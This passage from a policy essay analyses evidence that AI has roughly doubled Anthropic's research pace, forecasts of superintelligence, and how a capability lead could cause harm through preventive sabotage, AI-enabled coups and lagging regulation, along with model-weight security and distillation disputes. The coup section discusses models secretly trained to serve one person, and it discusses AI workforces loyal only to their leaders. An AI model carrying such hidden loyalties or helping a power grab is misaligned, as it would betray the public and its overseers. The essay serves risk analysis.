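That interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 might also have made the later rise look steeper. From the published benchmarks alone, a reader could reasonably believe that Anthropic had barely sped up or that it had nearly tripled its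 pace. METR based its central figure partly on evidence that Anthropic would not let it publish.

Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this. Brinsa reports that in August the company publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. The private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

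### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up in October 2026, but other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI they now tried far more. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI systems were not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Bot Mutiny reports that staff saw "signs of life".

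Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert METR's guess into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI. That figure follows if AI is credited with 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since $2^{0.8}$ is about 1.7.

Tadepalli argues that AI accounts for less than half of the increase. A company whose researchers suddenly produce many more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in research compute. In Greenblatt's model, if labour and research compute grow by the same factor, all labour, including new staff, accounts for only 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale.

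This objection reduces AI's direct share of the speed-up, but AI still matters because, on Tadepalli's account, the company buys the extra compute in response to what AI does for its researchers. The objection also affects how a lead would grow. If the speed-up requires a great deal of research compute as well as better AI, a follower without that compute would fall further behind even with an identical model, whereas it would speed up just as much if better AI were enough.

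### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have made the researchers themselves far more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

The argument attributes progress to two sources, training compute and software. Because training compute did not grow faster, software had to provide the whole speed-up. If each had contributed half of the old pace, software would need to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace; if software had contributed two-thirds, it would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for causes other than AI.

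Cotra assumes that labour and research compute matter about equally, so the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making software progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also become harder to find as research speeds up, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour each month. Cotra therefore estimates that about ten times as much labour is needed, equivalent to every researcher doing ten days' work each day.

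Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa notes that METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, since staff voted with emoji, and warns against confusing personal productivity with the company's pace. Cotra's calculation shows how researchers could be ten times as fast while the company is only twice as fast. But ten and twelve may be close only by chance, because small changes in the assumptions change Cotra's figure a lot. If research compute also grew faster, as Tadepalli suspects, a smaller boost to researchers from AI would explain the same doubling.

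Cotra then asks what happens if the process compounds, with better AI helping researchers build even better AI sooner. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also expect rapid change. They think AI will probably reach the level of a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that level, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026.

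Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to investigate, pointed to July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's data on how many research tasks it had automated pointed to late 2027, and extending its staff's reports of their own productivity pointed to mid-2028. The full model, limited to cases that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, gave a median date of February 2027. The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods draw on Anthropic's recent record and some draw directly on METR's estimate.

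The forecasters had also been surprised, which suggests their models left something out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's assessment. Mowshowitz thinks people who changed their minds a great deal after that assessment had been ignoring the evidence. But a model that badly underestimated the last year's speedup could be wrong in either direction about the next year's.

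### Would the acceleration sustain itself?

The extrapolations to superintelligence depend on a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, which produces even better AI. If the loop keeps speeding up without extra compute, the result is called a software intelligence explosion.

The condition for this is fairly simple. Suppose that each doubling of software quality multiplies the available research labour by $2^a$, and that multiplying labour by a factor $x$ multiplies total research effort by $x^b$ if compute stays fixed. Suppose also that each doubling takes $2^c$ times as much work as the one before. If $T_n$ is the time that the $n$th doubling takes, then

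$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = 2^{\,c - ab}$$

Progress accelerates if $ab$ is greater than $c$ and slows down if $ab$ is smaller. Suppose $a$ is 2 and $c$ is 1. With Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55 for $b$, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If a shortage of compute lowers the exponent to 0.45, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. Small errors in the estimates can therefore change the model's prediction from an explosion to a gradual slowdown, or the reverse.

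Davidson (2026), who studies AI's effects on society at Forethought, uses METR's findings to reassess each part of this loop in *Updates from METR report*. The findings most strongly affect $a$, how much research labour better AI provides. Anthropic seems to have gained a great deal of labour from about two years' worth of AI improvement at the old pace. Davidson would have expected such a gain to require more improvement.

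The evidence on $b$, the effect of extra labour when compute is limited, is much less clear. Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without expanding training compute any faster, which counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. Davidson finds it more plausible that compute eventually caps the speed-up at several times today's pace, and a doubling does not test that. Some algorithms may also work only at very large scales, in which case researchers could not discover them without ever larger training runs.

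Lorica stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year. Davidson gives this finding some weight, but METR was not confident in it, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

On $c$, the difficulty of further progress, Davidson thinks progress may be slightly easier than it had seemed, because AI does not explain all of the speed-up. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but that "it could still go either way". Lifland and colleagues are more confident. One of their forecasts uses a toy model of Davidson's that predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if the feedback loop sustains itself.

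Davidson's caution seems better supported for now, because nobody has yet observed a developer at the speeds where a compute bottleneck would matter most. But a lead can widen a great deal without self-sustaining acceleration. Davidson expects full automation to make progress much faster even if the pace then levels off. If it levelled off at five times the normal pace, a four-month lead would equal 20 months of progress at the normal pace. If the acceleration did sustain itself, it would continue until compute or some other limit stopped it, and even a lead of a few weeks could come to matter.

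### How large are today's leads?

METR's analysis of models from all developers does not give a reliable figure for the pace of Anthropic's rivals, which is needed to work out Anthropic's lead. The speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included these models. If 1.4 were the rivals' pace, Anthropic would have gained about six baseline months on them in a year. But Bot Mutiny reports that METR gave two possible explanations for the drop, both about measurement: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

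*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, brought more than eight months' worth of progress in two months. A rival that kept to the old pace would have fallen further behind by more than six months of its own work. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from AI, but it kept the details secret. So a developer can gain a large lead without automated research if it makes a discovery that others do not know how to copy. Anthropic may also have used more training compute, which a well-funded rival could match.

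Comparisons of public models miss part of the lead. Mowshowitz shows that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise an unchanged pace. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. If the leader keeps its models internal for $h_L$ months before releasing them and the follower for $h_F$ months, then

$$L_{\text{internal}} = L_{\text{public}} + h_L - h_F$$

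Two companies whose public models look equally good may have internal models that are months apart. If one holds its models back for six months and the other for two, the first has a four-month lead. If automation doubles the pace of research, that lead equals eight months of progress at the original pace.

The same correction applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which have tended to trail the best closed models by months. If an open-weight developer is six months behind the best public model and releases its models immediately, while the closed developer holds its models back for three months, the real gap is nine months. If research is moving at double speed, that gap equals 18 months of progress at the old pace, three times the six months that the public comparison would suggest. People who use open models also have far less compute to run them on. Mowshowitz quotes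 the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use perhaps 10,000 times as much compute on their own models as ordinary users do.

Public evidence does not show that any developer now holds a destabilizing lead. Anthropic could plausibly gain one, given its pace, its internal models and its record of keeping an important advance secret. But its rivals also use AI in their research, and OpenAI's Astra is rated Critical for cyber abilities, so Anthropic may not be alone at the frontier. If Anthropic were four months ahead, its lead would be about 8 baseline months under METR's central estimate. Whether that was destabilizing would depend on the abilities in which Anthropic was ahead.

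Developers could make the lead much easier to measure. Brinsa describes how METR dated a model by when most Anthropic employees gained access to it, which places unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all gave an outside evaluator those dates and scores on the same tests, the evaluator could calculate how many months apart the companies were.

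## How a secure, aligned lead can still cause harm

Even if nobody steals the leading developer's models and the models do exactly what the developer intends, harm could still come in three ways. A rival state might attack to stop the lead from growing, a small group might use the lead to take or entrench power, or new capabilities might arrive faster than laws and defences can adapt. The size of the lead needed for such harm ranges from very large to almost none.

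### Attacking before it is too late

War wastes lives and money, so two countries that roughly agree on how a war would end should be able to settle on something close to that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives two reasons they sometimes fail. The first is that countries hide or exaggerate their strength. The second is that a country that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to hold back later, which is a problem even if both sides know everything about each other.

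For example, suppose two states share something worth 1 a year, such as influence over a region. They are equally strong today, so each gets 0.5. One of them is home to the leading AI developer, and both expect that within a year this state will be strong enough to take 0.8, leaving its rival with 0.2. The rival could instead disrupt the AI project now and keep its half. If doing so reduces the rival's payoff by 0.1, it ends up with 0.4, which is more than 0.2, so it attacks the project.

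A deal would have been better for both. If the leader gave the rival 0.45 every year, the rival would do better than by attacking, and the leader would keep 0.55 instead of the 0.5 it would have after an attack. But a year later the leader could take 0.8, and no court or police force can hold a state to its word. The rival expects this and rejects the offer. Fearon calls this a *commitment problem*. Giving the rival more at the start does not solve it. Even if the leader gave up everything in the first year, the rival would get 1 that year and 0.2 in each of the next nine, or 2.8 in total, compared with 4 over ten years if it attacked.

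Neither state in this example is greedy or mistaken. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side has grown stronger, not because it expects an invasion. Secure weights and aligned models only make it more likely that the leader will reach 0.8.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalises the result. Let $\Delta$ be the shift in the rising state's chance of winning a war, and $d$ the fraction of the stakes that fighting destroys. If both sides care enough about the future, they fight when

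$$\Delta(1-d) > d$$

With a shift of 0.3 and a tenth of the stakes destroyed, the left side is 0.27, well above 0.1. The less an attack would destroy, the smaller the lead that can provoke it. A war that destroyed a third of the stakes would be worth fighting only to prevent a shift of more than 0.5, while an attack that destroyed 2% would be worthwhile to prevent a shift of just over 0.02. A rival that can disrupt AI research without destroying much may therefore attack in response to a modest lead.

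The speed of the shift in power also matters. If power shifted over several decades, the rival would have many good years first, and the leader could compensate it along the way. Automated research could compress the shift into months, because as research speeds up, a lead of the same number of months becomes a larger gap in capability. But the rival cares about AI progress only if it changes bargaining power, and if it doesn't, $\Delta$ is zero however large the lead is.

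Historical evidence suggests that this reasoning contributes to wars more often than it causes them alone. German leaders in 1914 accepted a serious risk of war partly because Russia's army was growing and Russia could not credibly promise to show restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. But Fearon doubts that preventive logic alone produced the First World War, and cites the political scientist Jack Levy's argument that it is rarely sufficient. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains that statistical tests are difficult because researchers have to measure how leaders expected the balance of power to change, which observed power does not show.

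### Mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI. They expect that rivals would preventively sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Alignment removes one reason for sabotage, which is the danger to everyone if the leader lost control of a superintelligence. Rivals would still have reason to act because a leader that kept control could dominate them.

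The attacks would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres and finally to wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states would foresee this and avoid the most threatening projects. To make the arrangement safer, they propose that rivals discuss in advance what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and let each other inspect them.

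Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), from RAND, points out that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting frontier AI development, adds that sabotage would mostly cause delay. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to a copy saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both projects continued at a slower pace.

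But a rival may still benefit from delay. In the earlier example, a rival that postpones the leader's advantage by a year receives 0.5 that year instead of 0.2, so it comes out ahead if it loses less than 0.3 by attacking. It faces the same choice the following year, so sabotage could become permanent. If the leader then protected its project so well that small attacks stopped working, the rival would have to accept its decline or try something more violent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

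Rivals would also have trouble knowing when to act. MIRI notes that AI speeds up research gradually, so a state could approach full automation without its rivals ever seeing an obvious moment to respond. Even METR could say only that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know much less than METR.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) explains how a state could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. Chips and data centres are fairly visible, but better algorithms are not. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed comparatively little hardware. The United States might mistake a Chinese stockpile of chips for a rush to superintelligence when China was only expanding its cloud services,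 and attack for no reason. It might also miss a new model design and fail to respond. Both mistakes become more likely as the internal-external gap grows.

Preventive war may even require uncertainty about whether power is shifting. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro find that if states could see each other's military investments perfectly, threats would deter a dangerous build-up before it began. A developer that conceals its best models creates a great deal of this uncertainty, even if its reasons are purely commercial.

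Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that many of these complaints are about the race to superintelligence and would apply without MAIM. They argue that states would spy on and sabotage each other anyway, and that openly discussing what would provoke an attack makes mistakes less likely. They also think deterrence can be useful without halting a project, because a state that expects sabotage has to spend resources on protection and may choose less threatening research. Deterrence doesn't require precise limits either. The United States has never defined exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. Some worry that automated research would move too fast for rivals to respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have the path to superintelligence taking months to years.

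This dispute is mainly about whether threats of sabotage would keep the peace. Both sides largely accept that a lead could tempt rivals to attack. If the criticisms are correct, the lead is more dangerous, because a rival would be unsure what it was seeing and limited attacks might not achieve much. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raise a more reassuring objection in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, where they question whether any state could gain a decisive advantage, given that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research might turn those months into an enormous gap. There is little direct evidence so far of the behaviour MAIM predicts. In April 2025 MIRI itself asked why states were not already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects, beyond restricting exports.

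### Nuclear weapons and the size of the shift

Fearon, who described the commitment problem in 1995, has since given a reason to think that AI might not cause a severe one. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AI is unlikely to let a state conquer a rival with well-protected nuclear weapons.

The attacker could escape retaliation only by destroying every weapon at once or intercepting every one launched. It would need to find submarines and mobile launchers simultaneously, and thousands of steps would have to go right without a rehearsal. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or hide weapons in the attacker's own cities. Fearon points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy compared with the United States but is still very dangerous to invade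 because of its nuclear weapons. American military superiority has not forced it to give them up. He argues that even a huge AI-driven economic boom would add little power to coerce a nuclear state over its vital interests.

In the worked example, if nuclear weapons stopped the rival's share from falling below 0.45, the shift would be only 0.05, and the left side of Powell's condition would be 0.045. That is below the cost of 0.1, so the rival would put up with its decline.

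States without nuclear weapons lack the protection those weapons give, and nuclear states also fight over things that matter less to them than survival. Fearon accepts that better targeting might help a state seize territory in some cases, such as a Chinese attack on Taiwan. He also accepts that a state able to disable its enemy's military networks while protecting its own could gain a great deal in conventional war, at least for a while.

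Leaders also act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller argues in the same collection. A government that expects its share to fall to 0.2 will act on that expectation even if the true figure is 0.45. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop this into a proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They trace much of the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to build human-level AI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They advise the United States to become resilient enough to cope with a rival's advances, whichever country builds such AI first. A state confident that it could cope would have less reason to attack.

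Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the 2025 volume, thinks the greatest risk is a long period when nobody knows what anybody else has. She suggests faster and more open development might be safer. Miles Brundage, also a contributor, disagrees because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. If Kreps is right, the internal-external gap may provoke rivals more than the lead itself does.

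A lead of ordinary size could plausibly provoke covert sabotage, which is inexpensive and deniable. Open war between nuclear powers would probably require a far larger lead, or a government that badly misjudged its size. The argument that a lead could provoke sabotage is therefore stronger than the argument that it could provoke war, but both rest mostly on theory and on what states have done with other technologies.

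### A small group takes power

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running. Even dictators depend on such people, as the summary of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out. In that paper, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this dependence by doing the work itself. They consider the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters, and they think a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

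A plot is less likely to be exposed when it needs fewer people. Suppose it needs 100 people, and each independently has a 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. If obedient AI systems replace all but five of these people, the chance rises to about 90%.

Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. An organisation's AI workforce might be loyal only to its leaders, so nobody would be left to refuse an unlawful order. Someone might secretly train a model to serve a particular person. Or a few senior people might gain exclusive access to superhuman AI abilities in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattack, and use them to build power until they could stage a coup.

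Secret loyalties would break the assumption that models do what their developer intends, at least if "developer" means the whole company. The other two dangers are compatible with that assumption, since an AI workforce that obeys the chief executive is still aligned. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* commented that alignment would seem to be working if AI systems seized a country and handed it to the person who had told them to. The reader also worried that such a person, by trusting AI with so much, would make it easier for misaligned AI to take over. Developers can train models to refuse to help with a power grab, but a model that obeys its developer will refuse only if the developer wants it to.

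Exclusive access is the danger most closely tied to a capability lead. It can arise when one AI project is far ahead of the others, or when only a few people inside the leading project can use its best models. The imaginary developer's lead of 15 baseline months creates the first condition, and keeping each model internal for six months helps create the second. If other companies, the police and the armed forces had equally good models, they could use them to detect and resist the plot.

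How much of a lead the plotters would need depends on their method. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, describes three methods:

- In a *military coup*, the plotters subvert existing armed forces. A short lead in cyberattack might be enough if those forces already relied heavily on AI systems.
- With *self-built hard power*, a private group creates its own AI-controlled forces. It would need factories and materials, and therefore a lead that lasted for years or a way to hide what it was building.
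- In *autocratisation*, an elected leader uses AI to dismantle checks and balances. This might need no lead at all, because mediocre AI systems could still replace officials who would otherwise have said no.

A developer could also entrench its power without a coup. If a government depended on one company's models for defence and administration, the company's owners could bargain from a very strong position without breaking the law. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which would weaken the owners' position.

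The evidence here is thinner than for preventive war. History supports the premise that rulers need cooperation, but nobody has observed AI replacing it on the scale a coup would require. The argument also concerns systems that surpass the best human experts in the relevant fields, and a company's overall lead does not show whether it has such systems. The danger is still hard to dismiss, because it becomes more serious the more power one expects AI to provide. Fearon observes that if AI really conferred godlike abilities, racing to acquire them would make little sense, because no accountability mechanism would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with them.

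### Laws and defences that arrive late

Rapid progress can also do harm without anyone attacking or plotting. When capabilities improve quickly, governments may be late to notice a new threat, such as a model that can help develop weapons, and developers may be late to test and install protections against it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) calls this danger *adaptation lag*.

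Clymer and colleagues explain that society's ability to limit the harm depends on the time between a developer's disclosure of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people. If others acquire the capability $L$ months after the leader does, and the leader waits $h$ months before telling the government, then the government has

$$W = L - h$$

months to prepare. With a six-month lead and four months of silence, it has two. Better weight security might lengthen $L$, but the developer can use up the extra time by keeping quiet. If it disclosed the capability at once, the lead would give defenders the full six months, which is one reason some people want a careful developer to be ahead.

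When Clymer and colleagues wrote, the American and British AI institutes assessed models only before outside release and could not track the models companies used internally. California's SB 53 has since narrowed this gap. But officials still need time to act on what they learn. In Astra's case, less than four weeks passed between OpenAI's first finding and the public release.

Delays can also pile up. Suppose that at the old pace AI produced one serious new threat a year, and a government could deal with one a year. It would always be somewhat late but would never fall further behind. If the pace doubled and the government worked no faster, its backlog would grow by one threat a year, or by two if the pace tripled. This example is simplified, since one good law can cover many threats and some require no new law. Governments can also use AI, but to keep up they would have to adopt it as quickly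 as the developers do.

This argument does not depend on one company being ahead. Institutions would fall just as far behind if two evenly matched companies both worked at double the old pace, and each might be more reluctant to slow down than a company with a comfortable lead. The lead matters mainly because the developer can hide it from the officials who have to prepare. Of the three arguments, this is the weakest objection to one company's lead but the strongest objection to relying on security and alignment safeguards, because research is already speeding up and neither safeguard limits its pace.

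How much harm a fast pace would do is less certain. Clymer and colleagues say adaptation lag is arguably already a problem. But their most serious scenario, in which AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year with little human help, depends on mechanisms they call speculative.

### From better AI to real power

Sceptics also argue that a lead in AI takes a long time to become a lead in anything else. If an AI system invents a new drone, people still have to build factories to produce it and train soldiers to use it. Fearon expects thousands of small decisions along the way, with different parts of each organisation wanting different things. More intelligence would not resolve all these conflicts. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) likewise suggest that the American military might have to change important parts of how it operates before it could exploit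 AI's potential.

These delays do not shrink a lead automatically, because rivals face them too. If the leader takes $T_L$ months to turn a new AI capability into something usable, and the follower takes $T_F$ months, the leader's advantage in practice is

$$L_{\text{practical}} = L + T_F - T_L$$

If the leader is six months ahead in AI and both countries need two years to build the new drone, the leader will have it six months before its rival. But if the rival has better factories and needs only 18 months, the two finish together and the leader gains nothing from its lead in AI. This fits Fearon's suggestion that the most important military effects of AI may depend on who can use it to improve their defence industry, an ability he thinks has more to do with society and government than with the AI.

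In his RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) extends the point beyond the military. He argues that countries are also competing over the long run to gain more from AI than they lose through accidents, misuse and disruption. He describes plausible scenarios in which a country or company that loses the sprint to advanced AI later pulls ahead because it manages these risks somewhat better. A developer that rushed a powerful system into use might damage its own economy while its rivals learned from the experience.

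Slow construction also gives other people time to respond. A private group could hardly build an army of robots without someone noticing, and a rival state could prepare countermeasures while the leader built its factories. But the rival could also use that time to attack, because it would see its position worsening while it was still strong enough to act.

The sceptics' argument is much weaker for software. A new way to break into a computer network needs no factory, so $T_L$ and $T_F$ may both be close to zero, in which case the leader keeps the whole six months. Persuasion and strategic planning need little construction either. A lead could therefore do harm in these areas long before it produced any new weapon.

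## What protecting model weights does to a lead

A rival can catch up with a leading developer by stealing its model weights. It can also steal the developer's research ideas, train on the outputs of its public models, hire its staff, read its papers or make the same discoveries independently. Weight security mainly prevents theft of the weights, so its effect on a lead depends on how much the rival gains in the other ways.

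### What RAND's security levels protect against

Developers usually describe weight security using RAND's (2024) five-level scale, which rates a system by the strongest attacker it could probably stop.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Resources behind one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
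| 3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, company insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but more access |
| 4 | Leading intelligence agencies in their routine operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

RAND lists 38 methods that could help someone steal a model, from cracking passwords to bribery, extortion and military takeover. Because states often know of software flaws that nobody else has found, RAND calls for four independent layers of protection at security level 4 and eight at level 5. In 2024 it judged that no company could yet reach level 5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, an early attempt to work out what a data centre would need, appeared only in 2026.

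Level 4 is roughly what Anthropic and Google recommend for fully automated research. At that level, a rival state's routine spying would probably fail, but an operation that the state treated as a top priority might succeed. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about these upper levels. Some thought level 3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

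A large model is harder to steal because its weights take longer to copy. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and at level 4 RAND recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave the building. If the weights filled two terabytes and the hardware let out one megabyte per second, a thief would have to copy continuously for 23 days. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be extremely useful, while others thought they would fail and also obstruct legitimate users.

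### Ideas, staff and independent discovery

Research ideas lack the bulk of model weights. RAND's 2024 security levels leave out a company's source code and the design of its models, partly because an engineer can carry a design out in their head. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the levels to cover the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that missed a year of these improvements would need nearly three times as much compute to match the leader.

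Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that some of the most valuable ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party, and that even amateurs could exploit former employees or trick current ones. Some leaks are deliberate. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

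A company that wanted to protect its ideas as well as its weights would have to restrict its researchers' work and personal lives. At level 4 for ideas, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include strict rules on foreign travel, reviews of what staff publish and a duty to report personal relationships. At level 5, researchers could not work on protected ideas from home and might live on site. A company could reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas, in which case the ideas behind much of its lead could still leak.

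No security measure prevents independent discovery. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "shelf life" for how long an idea stays valuable before someone else finds it or progress makes it obsolete. They note that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, and others for years. If a rival would have found an idea in two months anyway, perfect secrecy protects a two-month advantage.

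A rival that steals a model's weights can use the model at once. Stealing a training method would let it improve every later model, but only if it has enough compute, data and engineers. Automated research makes this difference smaller, because a stolen model that can do research can produce new methods for the rival. The rival would still need compute to run the model and test its ideas.

### How fast a lead leaks away

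The copying formula used earlier can cover all these routes together. Let $d$ be the number of baseline months that the leader gains on its rival each month through its own research, and let $k$ be the fraction of the gap that leaks away each month. Then

$$G_{t+1} = G_t + d - kG_t$$

and the gap stops changing when $G = d/k$. If $d$ is 1 and $k$ is 0.25, the gap settles at 4 baseline months, where the leader gains one each month and loses one. Halving the leak makes it settle at 8. Starting from 4, the gap would reach about 6.2 after six months and 7.2 after a year.

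Each route adds to $k$, so weight security removes only the part that comes from stolen weights. If theft accounted for 0.05 of the 0.25, stopping it would raise the gap from 4 to 5. But weight security has a larger effect on the gap as other routes close. If the other routes contributed only 0.05, stopping the same amount of theft would raise the gap from 10 to 20.

Automated research increases $d$ at the same time. If it doubled the leader's monthly gain while better security halved the leak, the gap would settle at 16 baseline months, four times its original size.

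Security can also slow the leader down. Suppose the leader works at twice the old pace and its rival at the old pace, so that $d$ is 1. If new precautions slow the leader by a quarter, its pace falls to 1.5 and $d$ falls to 0.5. Even if those precautions halved the leak, the gap would settle at 4, the same as before. Such a slowdown seems most likely with strict rules for protecting ideas, which stop researchers from talking to one another. Protecting weights interferes less with daily work, since most staff never need to copy them.

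The model leaves out several things that matter:

- Theft happens in jumps. A gap might grow undisturbed for a year and then nearly vanish overnight, which is harder to prepare for than a steady leak.
- A stolen model can speed up the rival's own research, which reduces $d$ as well as the gap.
- The leak is not constant. A rival may spy harder as it falls behind, and one with little compute may be unable to use what it learns.
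- There is only one rival, and the gap is a single number, so the model cannot show whether the lead is in translation or in cyberattack.

Independent discovery fits best into $d$, because it is part of the rival's own research.

### The accusations of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The agencies called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Moonshot alone allegedly drew on 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.

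The accusations concern the models' answers, so the companies could have done everything they are accused of without touching the weights. Training one model on another's answers is an ordinary technique. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further. A former Alibaba engineer said this appeals to companies short of compute because they can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it many times.

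RAND counts distillation among the ways to steal a model, and at level 3 it recommends limiting how many questions one account can ask. A lab can easily get around such limits by spreading its questions across many accounts. Lawfare reports that Anthropic traced 16 million exchanges with Chinese labs to 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each, which a busy honest customer could easily match. The security agencies suggested that developers secretly give suspected distillers slightly altered answers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that ordinary customers who were wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way to know it.

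China rejects the accusations. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes the commerce ministry's view that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The US agencies accept that distillation has legitimate uses but object to the scale and deception of the campaigns. They wrote only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker charge than saying it directed them.

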